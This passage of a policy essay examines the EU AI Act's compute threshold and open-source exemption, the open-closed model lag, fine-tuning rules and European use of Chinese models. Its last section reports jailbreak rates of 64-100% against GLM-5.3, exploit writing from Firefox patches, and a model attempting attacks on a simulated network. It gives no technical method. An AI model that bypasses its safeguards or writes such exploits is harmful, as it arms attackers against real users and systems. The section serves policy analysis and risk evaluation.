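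Measuring the lag on a single date can also mislead, because the lag grows daily until the next open release. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI published its weights on 4 November, and 93 days behind a month later. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 175 days behind when it was released on 1 December.

### What fits under a fixed line

A lag of a few months says nothing about whether the open model is above or below 10^25 FLOP. That depends on how efficiently developers train, and they keep getting better at it. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor r each year, then after t years it is

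C(t) = C(0) / r^t

With r = 3, a capability that took 10^25 FLOP costs 1.1 × 10^24 two years later.

Epoch AI's estimates allow a rough check on that rate. GPT-4, released in March 2023, took about 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP to train and scores 126 on the index. DeepSeek-V3, released 21 months later in December 2024, took 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP and scores 133. DeepSeek-V3 therefore used 6.4 times less compute, equivalent to a 2.8-fold fall per year.

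This rate comes from one pair of models and could be far off. DeepSeek-V3 scored higher than GPT-4, so matching GPT-4 exactly would have taken even less compute. But some of the difference in compute is between companies, rather than a result of progress over time. DeepSeek's R1 of May 2025 matched Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was three months older, with an eighth of the estimated compute, and that gap is probably too large to come from three months of progress across the field.

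The next table shows how much the rate matters. The last column gives the compute that a developer would have needed in December 2023, when legislators agreed on the threshold, to match a model trained with 10^25 FLOP in December 2026.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Cost of a 10^25 capability two years later | December 2023 equivalent of a 10^25 model from December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 2.5 × 10^24 | 8 × 10^25 |
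| 2.8-fold | 1.3 × 10^24 | 2.2 × 10^26 |
| 4-fold | 6.3 × 10^23 | 6.4 × 10^26 |

The largest model of 2023, Google's Gemini Ultra, took about 5 × 10^25 FLOP according to Kumar and Manning. Even at the slowest of these rates, a developer can now build a stronger model than any the legislators had seen and still qualify for the open-source exemption. DeepSeek's score, for example, rose by 13 points in the year between V3 and V3.2, which is more than the whole gap between open and closed models. Epoch AI's estimate of the compute rose by only about a quarter over the same period.

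Whether this is a flaw depends on what the threshold is for. The Act defines systemic risk by comparison with the most advanced models, so a model trained with 10^25 FLOP becomes less of a concern each year as the most advanced models improve. On that basis, France and Germany can reasonably argue that the threshold should rise. But someone who wants help attacking a hospital's network only needs a model good enough for that attack, whether or not better ones exist. For risks of this kind, a fixed threshold already becomes looser every year. If efficiency improves 2.8-fold a year, raising the threshold to 10^26 would immediately allow the capabilities that efficiency gains would otherwise allow in about 2.2 years.

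### More models above the line

Companies are also spending more compute, which pushes more models over the 10^25 FLOP threshold even as models below it become more capable. Kumar and Manning counted about 30 publicly available models above 10^25 FLOP in April 2025 and two above 10^26. Their median forecast for the end of 2028 is 165 above 10^25 and 81 above 10^26. At a constant growth rate, the number above 10^25 would reach about 64 in December 2026. Epoch AI's last count, in mid-2025, was 33.

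The forecast starts from the world's total AI compute, which Kumar and Manning expect to grow about 4.1-fold a year. They assign 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026, and 30% in 2027 and 2028. They divide this training compute among models of different sizes in the proportions seen between 2017 and 2023, when a class of models ten times larger received roughly ten times as much compute in total. The forecast depends heavily on the size of the largest run, which they vary between 5% and 50% of each year's training compute. Their data cover only notable models, so the median is more likely to be too low than too high, although some of the models will never reach the EU market.

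Few of the models above the systemic-risk threshold are open. By April 2025, NVIDIA, Meta and probably Mistral had each published one, which together made up about a tenth of the total. If that share held, roughly 16 open models would be above the threshold by the end of 2028, and their developers would have systemic-risk duties that the exemption does not remove. The exemption would then apply mainly to the second tier of open models, which would be stronger than today's best.

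Kumar and Manning also tried a threshold that moves with the largest training run and covers every model trained with at least a tenth of that run's compute. It would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year, which would suit an AI Office with a limited staff. But the threshold would rise as fast as the compute of the largest runs, which has grown four- or fivefold a year, and efficiency gains would further increase what models below it could do. The capability that developers could release without extra duties would therefore grow much faster than under a fixed threshold.

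### Fine-tuning and the one-third rule

Published weights spread further when other people adapt them, and the one-third rule allows a lot of adaptation before the modifier becomes a provider. When the modifier trains the whole network, the number of parameters (P) in the formula 6 · P · D is the same as in the original training, so the threshold depends only on the number of tokens (D). Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, so another company would have to train it on 9.5 trillion more, using about 1.3 million H100-hours, before it became a provider. A firm that fine-tunes GLM-5 on a billion tokens of its own documents uses about one 9,500th of that.

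The limit is lower for small models. A team that continued training EuroLLM-9B, the EU consortium's model, on 1.4 trillion tokens of legal text would cross it, because the original was trained on only 4 trillion. The team could still claim the exemption by publishing the new model under a qualifying licence. If the original is a systemic-risk model, anyone who modifies it past the limit also takes on the systemic-risk duties.

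People who modify a model often cannot find out how much compute its original training used. If they cannot estimate it either, the Commission sets their compute limit at a third of 10^25 FLOP for systemic-risk models and a third of 10^23 FLOP for all others. For a model the size of GLM-5, the second figure corresponds to training on about 140 billion tokens, compared with 9.5 trillion if the original compute were known. A developer that keeps its token count secret, as the exemption allows, can expose people who build on its model to a much stricter limit.

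The rule sensibly spares ordinary businesses from having to file model documentation when they customise a chatbot. It also means that people who remove a model's safeguards take on no duties under this chapter of the Act.

### European firms and Chinese models

In June 2026, US export controls forced Anthropic to briefly take Fable 5, one of its newest models, offline worldwide. Huxiu, drawing on the Financial Times, reports that this changed how European companies think about their suppliers, even though Washington later reversed the measure. At that month's G7 summit, Emmanuel Macron told Donald Trump and the heads of AI companies that a country able to cut off access overnight would hurt its own AI firms as well as their European customers. A company that has downloaded a model can keep running it whatever a foreign government decides.

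Several European companies have started using Chinese open models. Siemens expanded its partnership with Alibaba Cloud and is building Qwen models into its software for managing products from design to disposal. Floxy, an Estonian company, switched to DeepSeek-V3 and reported that its costs fell by about 92%.

These examples don't establish that the export controls caused the move. DeepSeek-V3 was already a year and a half old by June 2026, and Floxy's saving is a good enough reason to switch at any time. Huxiu gives no figures for how many firms changed supplier. It also says the systemic-risk threshold corresponds to about 70 billion parameters. That figure is not in the Act, and it is a poor guide because Meta trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 with well under the threshold of 10^25 FLOP.

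The EU's rules could in theory favour Chinese models. An American company with offices in Europe has to take the duties seriously, while a Chinese company without them may decide that the Commission can do little about weights already on thousands of machines. Western developers would then publish less and Chinese developers would fill the gap, so Europeans would have about as many open models as before, but more of them would be Chinese.

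The evidence for this is thin. According to the Financial Times report, companies from Silicon Valley to Europe are adopting DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi and GLM, and EU law can hardly explain a Californian start-up's choice. Price and quality can explain it, since the best Chinese open model is about three months ahead of the best American one on Raschka's measure. Western companies are also still releasing models, and Amazon, Meta, Mistral and Thinking Machines Lab have all published large ones since July 2026. Below 10^25 FLOP of training compute, a qualifying licence exempts Chinese and American developers from the same obligations.

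Comparing markets would be a clearer test. If companies in the EU used Chinese models much more than similar companies in Britain or Canada, where the Act doesn't apply, EU rules would be a plausible cause. Nobody seems to have made that comparison. The rules could also reduce the use of Chinese models in the EU, if the Commission used its new power to restrict market access against a Chinese developer that ignored them.

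Alicia García-Herrero, an economist at the think tank Bruegel, argues that Chinese open models have never been more attractive to Europe but warns that Europe cannot rely on them. China is considering export limits of its own. If it imposes them, a company that built its products on Qwen could keep using the weights it already has but would stop getting better versions.

### What wider access is good for

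Open weights have benefits besides independence. AISI, which spends much of its time on the dangers, says users can keep their data private, adapt the model to their work and count on it not to change or disappear. Some safety research, including part of AISI's own, also requires access to the weights.

Open models are often cheaper too, but the saving depends on the comparison. In AISI's hacking tests, tasks that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5 cost $0.28 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro. CAISI compared V4-Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, a small American closed model of similar ability, and found V4-Pro up to 53% cheaper on five of seven benchmarks and up to 41% more expensive on the other two. Much of the apparent saving from open weights is therefore available from a cheap closed model. But businesses that can switch to an open model are in a better position to bargain with closed suppliers, so open models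 also benefit people who never download them.

More than 30 companies, including NVIDIA, Microsoft and Meta, made the argument about competition in a July 2026 open letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership". According to Mills (2026), in *AI Regulation Draws Fire From EU AI Act Rules*, they warned that restricting open weights would concentrate AI development in a few closed companies. They also presented openness as a safety measure, because users can inspect and audit a model themselves instead of trusting its developer. The letter was about American policy, and Mozilla reports that Washington debated a ban that summer and decided against it. The signatories have money at stake. NVIDIA, for example, sells the chips people need to run downloaded models. The point about concentration still holds, but the claim about auditing is weaker because the training data usually stays private.

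Defenders of computer systems benefit too. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* reports that Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help protect itself when OpenAI's agents broke in. According to Baptista and Chen, Z.ai argued for GLM-5.3 on the grounds that small security teams and developers of open-source software should have tools as strong as those Anthropic gives to selected partners.

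### Capable weights without systemic-risk duties

GLM-5.3 is also the best example of the risk. In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) gave it Firefox security fixes that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model worked out which flaws the fixes repaired and wrote working attacks on six releases for about $1,000 each. An attacker could have read files and stolen saved passwords from a victim who only loaded a web page.

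In *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past the model's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time. They work for Anthropic, which sells closed competitors, so their comparison with Claude deserves some caution. But others have found the same problem in similar models. The nonprofit SaferAI reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of the offensive hacking or dual-use biology tasks it was given. Closed models can be jailbroken too. The Next Web mentions hundreds of universal jailbreaks in models from xAI and Google, though their developers can at least patch them.

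It isn't clear whether the systemic-risk duties apply to GLM-5.3. GLM-5 used about 6.8 × 10^24 FLOP. If GLM-5.3 comes from the same pre-training run, Z.ai could have added almost 50% more compute and stayed below the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. In that case, Z.ai had no duty under the Act to evaluate the model or reduce its risks, and its two-week delay for safety work was voluntary. The reason would be the compute threshold rather than the open-source exemption.

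Kimi K3 is probably above the threshold, and its safeguards were no better. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that they did not stop it from attempting attacks. In an attack on a simulated company network with no active defenders, it completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, against 28.5 for the best American models, and it took over the whole network in one of ten attempts. It never achieved the most serious kind of browser attack, which the best models managed on about half of the 41 tasks. The institutes tested it in July 2026, before the Commission could fine anyone, so the result shows how little Moonshot had done on its own but cannot show whether enforcement works.

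*Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (De Gregorio, 2025) recommends controlling specific dangerous abilities, such as reliably writing attacks on critical software, instead of judging whole models by their compute. That would catch an efficient model like GLM-5.3 and spare a large but harmless one. The Commission could do something similar by designating models below the compute threshold, but designation works badly for open weights because the duties start only after the decision, and by then anyone interested will have a copy.

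For now, the lag provides some protection. AISI describes it as time for defenders with access to the best closed models to find and fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without safeguards. In July it estimated that defenders have four to seven months, but many organisations take longer than that to update their software.
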